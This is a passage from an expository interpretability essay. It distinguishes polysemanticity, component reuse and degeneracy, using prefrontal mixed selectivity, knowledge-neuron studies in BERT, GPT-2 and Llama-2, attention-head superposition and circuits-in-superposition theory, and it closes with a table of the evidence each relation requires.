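These findings make it hard to label a region by what activates it, but they are weaker evidence that the region's operation changes. A mover head attends to different words when it receives different signals from other heads, but it still copies whatever it attends to. Searching for humans or vehicles could likewise have changed a region's input without changing what the region did with it. The evidence from blind people compares brains that developed differently, so it does not show that a region in one person's brain changes its operation between tasks.

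However, anyone who claims that a region performs one fixed operation has to name that operation and show that it predicts what the region contributes to a new task. Insisting that a better description must exist is not enough. Finding more tasks that activate Broca's area will not settle the matter, because both sides already accept that there are many. They disagree about whether a reused brain region performs the same operation each time, and that disagreement does not depend on whether any single neuron is polysemantic.

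### Neurons with mixed selectivity

Recordings from the prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in planning and working memory, are much closer to evidence of polysemanticity. Many neurons there have mixed selectivity, which *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* (2022) describes as the capacity to encode a combination of internal and external variables, such as which rule an animal is following and what it sees.

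Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) argue that prefrontal neurons must do more than one thing. When a monkey learns a demanding task, about 40% of randomly sampled prefrontal neurons become involved. If each neuron could serve only one task, two tasks would use up 80% of them and a third task would not fit. Fusi and other researchers also propose a benefit of mixed selectivity that is separate from this argument about capacity, and a small example shows how it works.

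Let a be 1 if a monkey has seen a certain object and 0 if not, and let b be 1 if the monkey is doing a recognition task and 0 if a recall task. A neuron further along has to respond when exactly one of a and b is 1, but it can only add up its weighted inputs and respond if the total exceeds a threshold.

If one input neuron responds to a and another to b, no choice of weights will make the output neuron respond only when exactly one variable is 1. The weighted sum of the inputs must stay at or below the threshold when both variables are 0, so the threshold cannot be negative. Each weight must exceed the threshold, because either variable alone should trigger a response. But then the two weights together exceed it too, so the output neuron also responds when both variables are 1.

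Now suppose there is a third input neuron with mixed selectivity. If its response is a + b, it doesn't help, because giving it a weight has the same effect as changing the weights on a and b. This is called linear mixed selectivity. If its response is a × b, the selectivity is nonlinear, and the problem has a solution.

| Situation | a | b | a × b | a + b − 2(a × b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
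| Object only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Recognition task only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With weights of 1, 1 and −2, the total is 1 in the two situations that should produce a response and 0 in the others, so any threshold between 0 and 1 separates the two cases.

We can also picture this geometrically, using each input neuron's activity as a coordinate. The neurons for a and b place the four situations at the corners of a square. Adding a neuron for a + b introduces a third dimension, but the four corners still lie in one plane. Adding a neuron for a × b instead lifts one corner out of the plane. There are 16 ways to divide four situations into those that should produce a response and those that should not. A simple readout can make 14 of these divisions when the corners lie in one plane, and all 16 when one corner is lifted out of it.

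The proposed benefit of nonlinear mixed selectivity is this increase in the number of dimensions that a population's activity occupies. *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes* (2025) describes it as letting simple readouts, such as linear classifiers, handle complex patterns of behavior. In the example, two variables occupy three dimensions, whereas superposition fits more features into a layer than the layer has dimensions. Mixed selectivity in the prefrontal cortex is therefore not a precedent for superposition, even though both can produce neurons that are hard to label.

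The best-known evidence for the extra dimensions comes from 237 prefrontal neurons in two monkeys. The monkeys saw two objects one after the other and had to remember the objects and their order. In some blocks of trials they had to recognize the sequence when it appeared again, and in others they had to recall it by looking at the objects in the right order. Four possible first objects, three remaining choices for the second and two tasks made 24 conditions. One neuron responded mostly to two of the objects when they came second, but only in the recall task and only after one particular first object.

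The experimenters estimated the number of dimensions from the number of ways a linear readout could divide the 24 conditions. The estimate rose to the maximum of 24 as they included more neurons, some of them artificial, created by relabeling the objects in real recordings. Simulated neurons that each responded to only one variable gave fewer than 8 dimensions.

When the monkeys made mistakes in the recall task, the number of dimensions fell, and the loss came from the nonlinear part of the responses. The identities of both objects could still be read from the neurons, so the monkeys had apparently not forgotten them. This fits the idea that nonlinear mixing helps the brain choose the right response, but the evidence is correlational. A lapse of attention, for instance, could have caused both the mistakes and the loss of dimensions.

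Mixed selectivity is the closest concept in neuroscience to polysemanticity because both concern what a single unit responds to. But the variables that a prefrontal neuron combines belong to a task that the experimenters designed, whereas cats and cars have no such connection. A neuron that fires only for one object in one task could have a single, specific meaning. A neuron that computes a + b is more like one that responds to both cats and cars, since its activation does not reveal which variable caused it, but this linear mixing adds no dimensions to the representation. Most of the recorded neurons fit neither example neatly, and the experimenters ruled out the possibility that each one responded to only a single condition.

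It is also unclear how common nonlinear mixing, the useful kind, is. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity* reports only marginal linear mixed selectivity in recordings, which would make most mixing nonlinear. But *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* (2022) found only limited nonlinear selectivity in both areas it compared, though more in the prefrontal area.

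Fusi and colleagues call these neurons "multitaskers" and write that they behave "as if they are members of different ensembles". This resembles a description of component reuse, but recordings alone cannot establish reuse in the brain or in a language model. Experimenters would have to silence one of these neurons, or a group of similar ones, during each task and check whether the animal performed worse.

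## "Degenerate" knowledge neurons in language models

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, applied the biological term "degenerate" to individual neurons in language models. They looked for sets of neurons where at least one neuron must be active for the model to state a fact, such as "the capital of Tanzania is Dodoma". Their work builds on an earlier proposal that researchers can trace a fact to a handful of neurons.

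### Locating knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, introduced the term "knowledge neuron" for an MLP neuron that helps express a particular fact. They studied BERT, a model that fills in missing words. Given "The capital of Ireland is ___", they scored each neuron by its influence on the probability of "Dublin":

score = a × ∫₀¹ P′(αa) dα.

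Here a is the neuron's normal activation, P(x) is the probability of the right answer when the neuron is held at x, and P′ is the slope of P. The formula adds up the changes in probability as the neuron rises from zero to its normal value. Since only one neuron changes, the total is P(a) − P(0), which is how much the probability of the right answer would drop if the neuron were set to zero.

For each wording of a fact, Dai and colleagues selected the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the top one, then kept only those that recurred in most wordings. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. The number is small partly because they adjusted the recurrence threshold until the average fell between two and five. Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero reduced the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%.

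The score is poorly suited to finding degenerate neurons. Zeroing a neuron with a perfect backup changes nothing, as with either of the calculator's product routes, so the neuron would score zero and not count as a knowledge neuron. Chen and colleagues use a different baseline, the neuron's activation when one word of the query is hidden, but a neuron with a perfect backup would still score close to zero.

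### Finding degenerate pairs

Chen and colleagues tested multilingual versions of BERT and GPT in English and Chinese, as well as the ordinary BERT and GPT-2. They first suppressed each of a fact's knowledge neurons alone, and kept those whose suppression reduced the answer's probability by no more than a low threshold. They then suppressed these neurons in pairs, and called a pair degenerate if suppressing both neurons reduced the probability by more than a high threshold.

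Their definition allows sets of any size, but ten neurons have 1,023 possible subsets and only 45 pairs, so they searched only for pairs. This can hide how the neurons are grouped. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 together can produce an answer, and so can neurons 3, 4 and 5, but each group needs all its members. Suppressing one neuron from each group disables both groups, so the search would return six pairs instead of the two groups.

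Some choices of threshold also let through neurons that don't make up for each other. With a low threshold of 5 percentage points and a high one of 8, two neurons that each add 4.5 points would pass, because losing one causes a drop of 4.5 points and losing both causes a drop of 9. The test excludes such cases only if the high threshold is at least twice the low one.

### Using the neurons to check facts

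Chen and colleagues then used these neurons to detect false statements. They made these by replacing the right answer with another of the same type, such as Dodoma with Dar es Salaam. For each relation (a type of fact, such as "capital of"), they found degenerate neurons using some of the facts and tested them on the rest. They classified a statement as true if the neurons' average activation score exceeded a threshold.

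They compared this with asking the model directly. The F1 score in the table combines precision (the share of accepted statements that are true) with recall (the share of true statements that are accepted).

| Model and language | F1, asking the model | F1, degenerate neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT, English | 0.362 | 0.541 |
| Multilingual GPT, English | 0.021 | 0.433 |
| Multilingual BERT, Chinese | 0.020 | 0.654 |
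| Multilingual GPT, Chinese | 0.0004 | 0.669 |
| BERT, English | 0.460 | 0.535 |
| GPT-2, English | 0.021 | 0.415 |

The baseline scores are hard to interpret. When asked directly in Chinese, multilingual GPT had a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.0002. Under the usual definitions, these scores are possible only if at most one in 5,000 test statements was true, which would be a strange design for such a test.

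We would learn little about degeneracy even if the improvement were reliable. The neurons were identified using one group of facts and tested on another, so they must respond to something that facts of the same relation share. The experiment also did not compare them with ordinary knowledge neurons.

### From pairs to clusters

*Cracking Factual Knowledge* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the pairs with groups of any size, called base degenerate components. Under the new definition, the model should assign about the same probability to the answer with any one component as with all of them, and a far lower probability with none.

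The method finds the components by grouping knowledge neurons by the strength of their connections. The distance between neurons in adjacent layers is 1/|w|, where w is the weight connecting them, so strongly connected neurons are close together. For neurons in layers further apart, the distance is the sum of the distances along the shortest path. The method then gradually raises a distance limit and merges neurons within it.

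Suppose a and b are 0.5 apart, c is 1 from b, and d is 5 from b. The group {a, b} forms when the distance limit reaches 0.5, and c joins at 1. The group {a, b, c} then lasts until the limit reaches 5, when d joins. The method favors groups that last over a wide range of limits, and keeps them only if they also give the answer a high enough probability.

In GPT-2, suppressing some but not all of a fact's components reduced the answer's probability by 9.3% on average, while suppressing all of them reduced it by 55.6%. If the components' effects added up, partial suppression would have reduced the probability by about half as much as full suppression, or 27.8%, because the partial sets contain half of the components on average. Llama-2 7B showed a similar pattern, with reductions of 8.4% and 49.9% for facts with five components.

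These results fit the idea that one component can be enough, but that can be true even if no component takes over when another is lost, as with two parallel routes to an answer. Suppose two components always add 3 points each to the right answer's lead over its only rival. A lead of L gives the right answer a probability of 1/(1 + e^−L), which is 99.8% with both components, 95.3% with one and 50% with neither.

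Several of the reported drops in probability, including one for the new method, also exceed 100%, which is impossible. Perhaps some averages count increases as drops. The general pattern may well be right, but the exact sizes of the drops are doubtful.

The same comparison casts doubt on the original pairs. Suppressing both members of a pair reduced the answer's probability by only 0.9% in GPT-2 and 2% in Llama-2. The test used different data from the 2023 paper, but in this test the models did not need either member of a typical pair.

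### Robustness

*Cracking Factual Knowledge* also tests whether degenerate neurons help models handle errors in a query, such as a deleted or replaced word. The errors lowered the probability of the correct answer more when these neurons were suppressed than when random neurons were. Doubling the degenerate neurons' activations let the models correctly answer some corrupted queries they had previously got wrong.

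This suggests that the neurons support the answer when the query is damaged, but not that they help because they can replace one another. Strengthening any neurons that favor the right answer could have the same effect. A better comparison would use neurons that have an equally large combined effect on the answer but cannot replace one another.

The new fact-checking results do include ordinary knowledge neurons, which had an F1 score of 0.500 in GPT-2 and 0.468 in Llama-2. The degenerate ones scored 0.508 and 0.502. If half of the statements were true, accepting all of them would score 0.667, so neither kind of neuron would be much use for checking facts. The degenerate neurons reached 0.667 in GPT-2 and 0.682 in Llama-2 only when the researchers used the right answers to locate them.

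### Several neurons for one fact, several facts for one neuron

Chen and colleagues describe two relations between degenerate neurons and facts: several neurons support the same fact, and each of them may also hold other facts. They use the second relation to distinguish degeneracy from redundancy, because deleting a degenerate neuron may leave one fact intact but damage another.

The tests in both papers cover only the first part. They examine one fact at a time, so two exact duplicates would pass them. To show that a pair is degenerate, an experimenter would have to suppress each neuron alone while testing many other facts. Suppressing each member of a degenerate pair should damage some facts that suppressing the other does not, whereas suppressing either of two duplicates should damage none.

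A neuron that holds several facts could be an example of component reuse, polysemanticity or both. A neuron that responds to "capital of" could help the model recall the capitals of Tanzania, Ireland and Canada while having only one meaning. Dai and colleagues' data fit this possibility, since two facts of the same relation shared 1.23 knowledge neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for two facts of different relations.

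A neuron can also help a model recall many facts about one person. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuron in Qwen2.5-7B that responds consistently to Barack Obama, including most variant spellings of his name. Multiplying its activation by −3 reduced a measure of recall about Obama from 1 to 0.123, but left recall about Donald Trump at 0.996. Suppressing one neuron selectively damaged recall for 131 of the 200 people, places and other entities tested. The effects were weaker in the other six models.

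Like the addition feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the Obama neuron appears to have one meaning and many uses. The experiment does not rule out backup neurons, because a multiplier of −3 reverses the neuron's effect, which might overwhelm another neuron that could have made up for its absence.

Chen and colleagues' group later attributed the sharing of neurons to polysemanticity in *The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues that models know more facts than they have neurons, so a neuron must serve several facts, and it cites superposition as the cause. In support, it notes that Gemma-2 2B has about 230,000 MLP neurons but learned from some 2 trillion tokens. However, the number of tokens does not measure the number of facts, and a neuron can serve several facts without having several meanings.

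Nor does a model need to assign facts to neurons at all. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) describes a simple memory that gives each fact an input direction k and an output direction v, and stores all the facts in one matrix,

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + v₃k₃ᵀ + …

If the input directions are perpendicular and have length 1, multiplying W by k₂ returns exactly v₂. Even a few facts can each be spread across the whole matrix, so shared storage alone doesn't show that the matrix is short of space.

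*The Knowledge Microscope* recorded the activity of neurons associated with five relations while varying how many of the test facts belonged to those relations. The neurons were active even when none of the facts did, whereas features from sparse autoencoders were much more selective. So the neurons also respond to other facts, but they could be responding to something general, such as a question that calls for a name.

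To test for polysemanticity, we would need to know what activates each neuron across ordinary text. To test for reuse, we would need to know which facts the model recalls less well when each neuron is suppressed on its own.

In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) selected 3,000 neurons for each of 12 relations in Llama-2 and suppressed each set while testing every relation. Suppressing the neurons selected for the relation between a star and its constellation also reduced accuracy on the relation between a landmark and its continent. Liu and colleagues suggest that both relations involve location, which would mean that the same neurons are reused with a single meaning. But because 3,000 neurons were suppressed at once, the two relations could instead depend on different neurons within the set.

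### Whether the neurons store facts

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) question whether knowledge neurons contain knowledge. Using Dai and colleagues' method on BERT, they traced the choice between "this" or "that" and "these" or "those" to two neurons, one for singular and one for plural. If the method locates grammar as readily as facts, its success with facts is not evidence of a special store of factual knowledge.

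Even the grammatical interpretation overstated what these neurons store. Suppressing the plural neuron also made "scattered" less likely, although "scattered rioting" is grammatical. Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons reflect which words tend to occur together, and call the stored information "token expression patterns". Suppression changed the model's choice in at most 5.2% of cases.

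Degeneracy could also explain that last result. If other neurons also support the right word, suppressing one or two should rarely change the answer. Niu and colleagues' other evidence is harder to explain this way. They used ROME, a method that edits MLP weights, to make GPT-2 XL complete "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome". Given "Ottawa is the capital of", the edited model still continued with "Canada". The edit had changed one way of expressing the fact and left another intact.

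*Cracking Factual Knowledge* acknowledges limitations, citing Niu and colleagues, but replies only that analyzing knowledge neurons remains valuable. The same group responded more fully in *Knowledge Localization* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024), which concedes part of the criticism. They located neurons separately for different wordings of each fact. In Llama-3 8B, 77% of facts had little overlap between wordings according to all three methods of locating neurons. For these facts, erasing the neurons found with one wording hardly affected the others. They now link such neurons to the query rather than the fact.

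This casts doubt on some apparent degeneracy. Sets of neurons that respond to different wordings may not be able to replace each other, just as circuits found for different prompts may not.

In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) reports a more serious problem in the last layer of GPT-2 Small. Across 20 factual prompts, Dai and colleagues' method selected many of the same neurons repeatedly, including eight that appeared for at least 16 prompts. Zeroing the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each prompt raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 8 percentage points. Balogh argues that these neurons adjust predictions assembled earlier in the model rather than storing facts. The result covers one layer of one small model, so it does not show that the neurons found in BERT or Llama-2 work the same way.

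If Niu and colleagues are right, degeneracy could still hold for predicting words. Two sets of neurons could each be enough to make "Dodoma" the most likely continuation of a sentence, whether or not either contains the fact that Dodoma is Tanzania's capital. The suppression results from GPT-2 and Llama-2 would still be evidence for this narrower claim, subject to the doubts about their size. But they would no longer support Chen and colleagues' view that degenerate neurons give a model a secure grasp of facts, because a model could have several ways to complete one sentence and still fail when someone rephrases it.

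## Inferences from one relation to another that fail

In work on knowledge neurons, Chen and colleagues attributed the sharing of neurons between facts to polysemanticity, although a neuron with a single meaning can support many facts. Surveys and research papers on other parts of networks make similar inferences, often within a single paragraph.

### Wording that joins the relations

The January 2026 review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* moves from neurons with overlapping features to a head with several functions, then adds: "If attention heads exhibit superposition, ablating a single head disrupts multiple unrelated functions simultaneously." This disruption does not depend on superposition, because ablating a head with two functions removes both, whether their outputs overlap or are perpendicular.

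He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, cite the several behaviors of successor heads as part of their evidence for "attention superposition". Those behaviors show that one head can do several jobs, but they don't show that the layer has run out of capacity.

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) starts from something closer to degeneracy. Several heads appeared to do the same thing on average, but the paper suggests that they "may be acting in superposition". Their attention differed on individual sequences, and sharpening one head's attention often made the whole model worse. This is good evidence that the heads depend on one another, but heads can depend on one another without representing more features than they have dimensions. The paper calls the evidence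 preliminary.

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) infers polysemanticity from overlap between classes of text. It selects the 30% of neurons in GPT-2 that are most active for each class and counts a neuron as polysemantic if it is selected for more than one. For IMDB, a set of film reviews sorted into positive and negative, the overlap was more than 60%, which the paper calls "a high degree of polysemanticity". But a neuron that responds to any film review would be selected for both classes. Two random selections of that size would also share 30% of their neurons on average.

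In *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons*, Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2025) cite another paper's parallel with the brain's plasticity and take it to suggest that superposition is "not merely a technical artifact but a systemic organizational principle". But plasticity is the brain's ability to change with experience, and a neuron in a trained network can respond to both cats and cars while its weights stay fixed.

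### Texts that keep them apart

A few quotations cannot show how common these inferences are, and other authors avoid them. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) states that polysemantic neurons do not by themselves imply superposition. It adds that sparse autoencoders can find interpretable features even without superposition, so finding such features does not settle what causes polysemanticity either.

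The blog post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* says that most written sources on superposition clearly distinguish it from polysemanticity. Its author had met the confusion mainly among researchers and grantmakers, some of whom proposed projects based on it. For instance, a method that assumes a small number of features can untangle features that do not line up with neurons, but it will not work if the layer has more features than dimensions. The author admits to having no demonstration of polysemanticity without superposition in a real model. The post describes superposition as an explanation for polysemantic heads as well as neurons, so it distinguishes polysemanticity from its explanation but does not distinguish what a part represents from what it does.

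In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) distinguishes neurons and heads, which are places in the architecture where computation happens, from features, which are hypotheses about the variables the model uses. Zhao says that keeping them apart "prevents a common confusion".

### From damage in two tasks to polysemanticity

If ablating a part harms two tasks, it does not follow that the part is polysemantic, unless it contributes to those tasks by responding to unrelated things. For example, suppressing the Obama neuron in Qwen2.5-7B damages the recall of many facts, but all of them are about Obama.

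The inference from component reuse to polysemanticity is easy to miss when one sentence covers both, as when Pichat and colleagues write that a targeted change to a model "can simultaneously affect multiple tasks or concepts". An effect on several unrelated concepts is a better reason to suspect polysemanticity than an effect on several tasks, since the part may have one meaning that all the tasks need.

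Barez and colleagues avoid the inference by requiring two kinds of evidence. By their definition, a neuron is polysemantic if two distinct concepts each activate it strongly and interventions on those activations affect the model's behavior for both. The drawback is that polysemanticity then depends on what later layers do. A neuron that responds to cats and cars would not qualify if its response to cars had no effect on the model's behavior. The definition requires only that the concepts be distinct, so a neuron that detects canines could qualify by responding to dogs and wolves, although elsewhere Barez and colleagues describe the concepts as seemingly unrelated.

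### From shared parts to a shortage of dimensions

A part that serves many tasks does not show that the network lacks the dimensions to keep them apart. The strongest evidence for this inference comes from small transformers in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025), which were trained to solve several regression tasks at once. When there were two heads for every task, each task ended up with its own pair. When there were fewer, some heads served more than one task, which the paper calls superposition. With three heads and two tasks, all three heads contributed to both tasks.

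A shortage of heads, rather than dimensions, caused the sharing in these models. But sharing implies a shortage only if the network would have given each task its own part had there been room. That was true of the regression tasks, but not of the transformers trained to follow several hidden processes, where some heads served several processes even though each process had its own perpendicular directions. When two tasks need the same operation, as with copying names and copying colors, a network may gain nothing by building it twice.

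*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* itself describes a result that fits poorly with a severe shortage of capacity. Researchers removed 79% of the attention heads they had tested in a translation model, and its score on a standard measure of quality stayed within 0.15 points of the original. This does not prove that the model had spare capacity, because some of those heads may matter for texts outside the test. But anyone who attributes shared heads to a lack of capacity should also explain why so many heads seem dispensable.

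### From separate features to separate tasks

Anyone who wants to edit one ability without disturbing others might naturally hope that separating features will also separate tasks, though none of these texts explicitly says so. Zhao notes that superposition can make a single edit affect several features at once. If sparse autoencoders could isolate each feature, that side effect should disappear.

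Splitting a network into features that each have one meaning would also separate its tasks only if each feature contributed to a single task. The addition feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku has one meaning, but it helps to predict both the end of an arithmetic problem and the year of a journal volume.

Narrower parts can still be shared between computations. He et al. trained a replacement for attention layers with hundreds of times as many heads as the original, each able to write along only one direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, three of these heads carry information about the first number in "36+62=". One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three descriptions. Each description is simple, but the two last-digit heads should also be active for 16 + 50, so suppressing either would probably disturb many other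 sums.

Separating features does remove some unwanted links. With the neuron for cats and cars, an experimenter who could suppress only the cat feature should be able to leave car recognition intact. But captioning pictures of cats and counting the cats in a picture would still get worse, because both tasks depend on information about where the cats are.

The separation may also be incomplete. Zhao points out that an autoencoder trained to reconstruct activations cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together in the data.

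### From reused brain regions to polysemantic neurons

Evidence that brain regions serve many tasks is not enough to predict polysemantic neurons. A region's individual neurons may not share its many uses, since language and music could activate the same region through different neurons. Even a part that is reused need not have several meanings, as GPT-2 Medium's mover heads show.

*The Generalist Brain Module* (2025) summarizes neural reuse as a claim about brain regions, the scale at which it was originally made. It also describes how some researchers responded to the evidence by giving up the idea that a region is a specialized module, but proposing that a much smaller structure, the cortical column, might still be a module of some kind. People who agree that regions are reused can therefore disagree about the parts inside them.

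Recordings of mixed selectivity are a better precedent because they come from single neurons, though they are not a precedent for superposition.

### How the verdict depends on the grain

The number of jobs a part has can depend on how finely a researcher divides the network. In Pythia-1.4B, one head handles both succession and acronyms. In the smaller Pythia-160M, He and colleagues found one narrow head for succession and another for acronyms. If the head in the larger model could be split in a similar way, the head would have two jobs and each part inside it would have one.

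The grain can also affect apparent degeneracy. One of the narrow heads in Pythia-160M completes repeated phrases in which the next word is "you". It corresponds about equally to two of the model's original heads, both induction heads. Someone counting original heads would find two parts doing similar work and might take one for a backup, whereas the narrow head counts as a single part. He and colleagues found that about 25% of their narrow heads were spread over several original ones, though their method could find such combinations and made every part narrow by design.

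Whether two circuits are the same can also depend on whether we compare their nodes or their connections. Two of GPT-2 Small's circuits for identifying the indirect object have the same nodes but different connections. The evidence from Makou and colleagues concerns connections between components and leaves open whether circuits made of features also come in many interchangeable versions.

Biologists have to make a similar choice about what counts as structure. Paclet and Duprat discuss an illustration from another review in which four neurons send signals to a fifth, which fires when its input reaches 10. If each of the four supplies 12, any one is enough, and the review calls them redundant. If they supply 7, 6, 4 and 3, the fifth neuron fires for 7 + 4 and for 6 + 4 but not for 6 + 3, and the review calls the sufficient combinations degenerate. Only the connection strengths differ between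 the two cases. Paclet and Duprat observe that the second case would also be redundant if we counted only the cell bodies as structure.

Whether two things have the same function also depends on which output is chosen. Two commands that bend an elbow by 43° and 47° have the same function if only the rough angle matters, but not if the timing of each nerve signal matters.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that there is no one true way to divide a network. Mechanisms sit inside other mechanisms, as ion channels sit inside a neuron, and the best level depends on what the researcher wants to explain or control. This is a good reason to allow several grains of analysis, but it does not make the conclusions arbitrary. Once a researcher has specified what counts as a part and as the same behavior, an experiment can show whether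 the claim is true. It is a mistake, though, to collect evidence at one grain and draw the conclusion at another.

### Whether the three are one phenomenon

One could reply that polysemanticity, component reuse and degeneracy are the same thing at different scales. Several features share a neuron's activation, several tasks share a head's output, and several circuits share a network's behavior.

*Circuits in Superposition 2* provides the best support for this reply. It describes how to combine many small networks into a large one that has too few neurons to give each small network its own set. Several small networks therefore share each neuron, which works if only a few of those networks are active at a time. If the small networks perform unrelated tasks, the shared neurons are both polysemantic and reused. In that case, a shortage of neurons causes both relations.

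The scales do not follow the same law, however. Suppose the large network has D neurons per layer, each small circuit has d, and at most z circuits are active at once. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the number of circuits that fit is about

D² / (z²d²).

For D = 1,000, d = 10 and z = 4, this gives 625 circuits, compared with 100 if each had its own neurons. Doubling D raises the number of circuits to 2,500, whereas the number of features that the layer could store, without later layers computing with them, grows exponentially with D. The number of circuits grows more slowly because errors from inactive circuits enter the active ones and build up from layer to layer. We therefore cannot infer how many tasks a network can handle from a theory of storage.

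The construction also does not produce degeneracy. It copies each neuron of a small circuit onto several neurons of the large network, and later layers read the average of the copies. With five copies, removing four leaves the signal at one fifth of its strength, so no copy can replace the others. A circuit that loses all five copies of a neuron has no other route for that signal. The construction is designed by hand, so it shows what a network could do rather than what training produces.

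Redundancy can also lead to polysemanticity. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* lists training noise as a possible cause of polysemanticity, because noise such as dropout can favor storing a feature on several neurons. Suppose a layer has 200 neurons and stores each of 100 features on three of them. That makes 300 assignments, or an average of 1.5 features per neuron, so some neurons must carry more than one feature even though the layer has twice as many neurons as features.

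Two relations can be linked in some networks and still be distinct. A change of scale can merge or split parts, but it cannot guarantee that a part with many uses has a substitute. An attention head might contribute to ten tasks and have no substitute in any of them, while another might contribute to only one task and have an exact substitute.

### The evidence each relation needs

| Relation | Evidence needed | Evidence that is not enough |
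|---|---|---|
| Polysemanticity | The unit responds to unrelated things across a broad range of inputs | Ablating the unit harms two tasks |
| Component reuse | Matched interventions show that the part contributes to each task | The part is active during both tasks |
| Degeneracy | Each route can produce the behavior without the other | Removing one route does no harm |

A test for polysemanticity should include inputs that activate the unit moderately as well as those that activate it most strongly. Pichat and colleagues report that, in GPT-2 and other models, different concepts tend to activate a neuron at different strengths, so a list of top examples could show only one of a neuron's meanings. The researcher also has to check whether the inputs share a property, as two classes of film review obviously do. Even convincing evidence that a unit has unrelated meanings would not establish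 why it has them.

For component reuse, the experimenter should intervene on the same part in the same way in both tasks, and compare the effect with that of similar parts. The ablations of GPT-2 Small's head 10.2 had this form, because they tested every head in the layer on both digits and web addresses. The scores also need a common scale. Zhao describes a standard one for patching a normal ("clean") activation into an altered ("corrupted") run:

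recovery = (patched score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score).

Suppose a patch raises the score from −1 to 3 in one task, where the clean score is 4, and from 2 to 6 in another, where the clean score is 10. Both scores rise by 4 points, but the patch recovers 80% of the lost performance in the first task and 50% in the second. A third task that should not need the part is a useful control, because an ablation that harms performance on every task may have disrupted the model as a whole. If the part passes these tests, the experimenter still has to check whether it performs the same operation in both tasks.

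Degeneracy is the hardest of the three to establish with ordinary ablations. As *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* acknowledges, ablations mainly test whether a part is necessary. When two routes are each sufficient, neither is necessary, so the experimenter has to disable each route alone and then both, as with the calculator's two ways to multiply. Adding a feature's direction to the activations can show that the feature is enough to produce a behavior, but Zhao warns that this may bypass the computation that normally produces the feature. In that case, the result is evidence about only the last part of a route.

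Parts that are each sufficient for a behavior may still be exact duplicates. Paclet and Duprat therefore set a stricter standard, under which researchers must find several solutions that produce the same behavior, describe how each is organized, and test them in conditions for which they were not selected. They examined three influential studies and concluded that none met this standard. Testing in one new condition may not be enough to distinguish different solutions from duplicates. In experiments, two circuits that drive the teeth in a crab's stomach behaved alike at first and differently under one disturbance, but remained indistinguishable under another.
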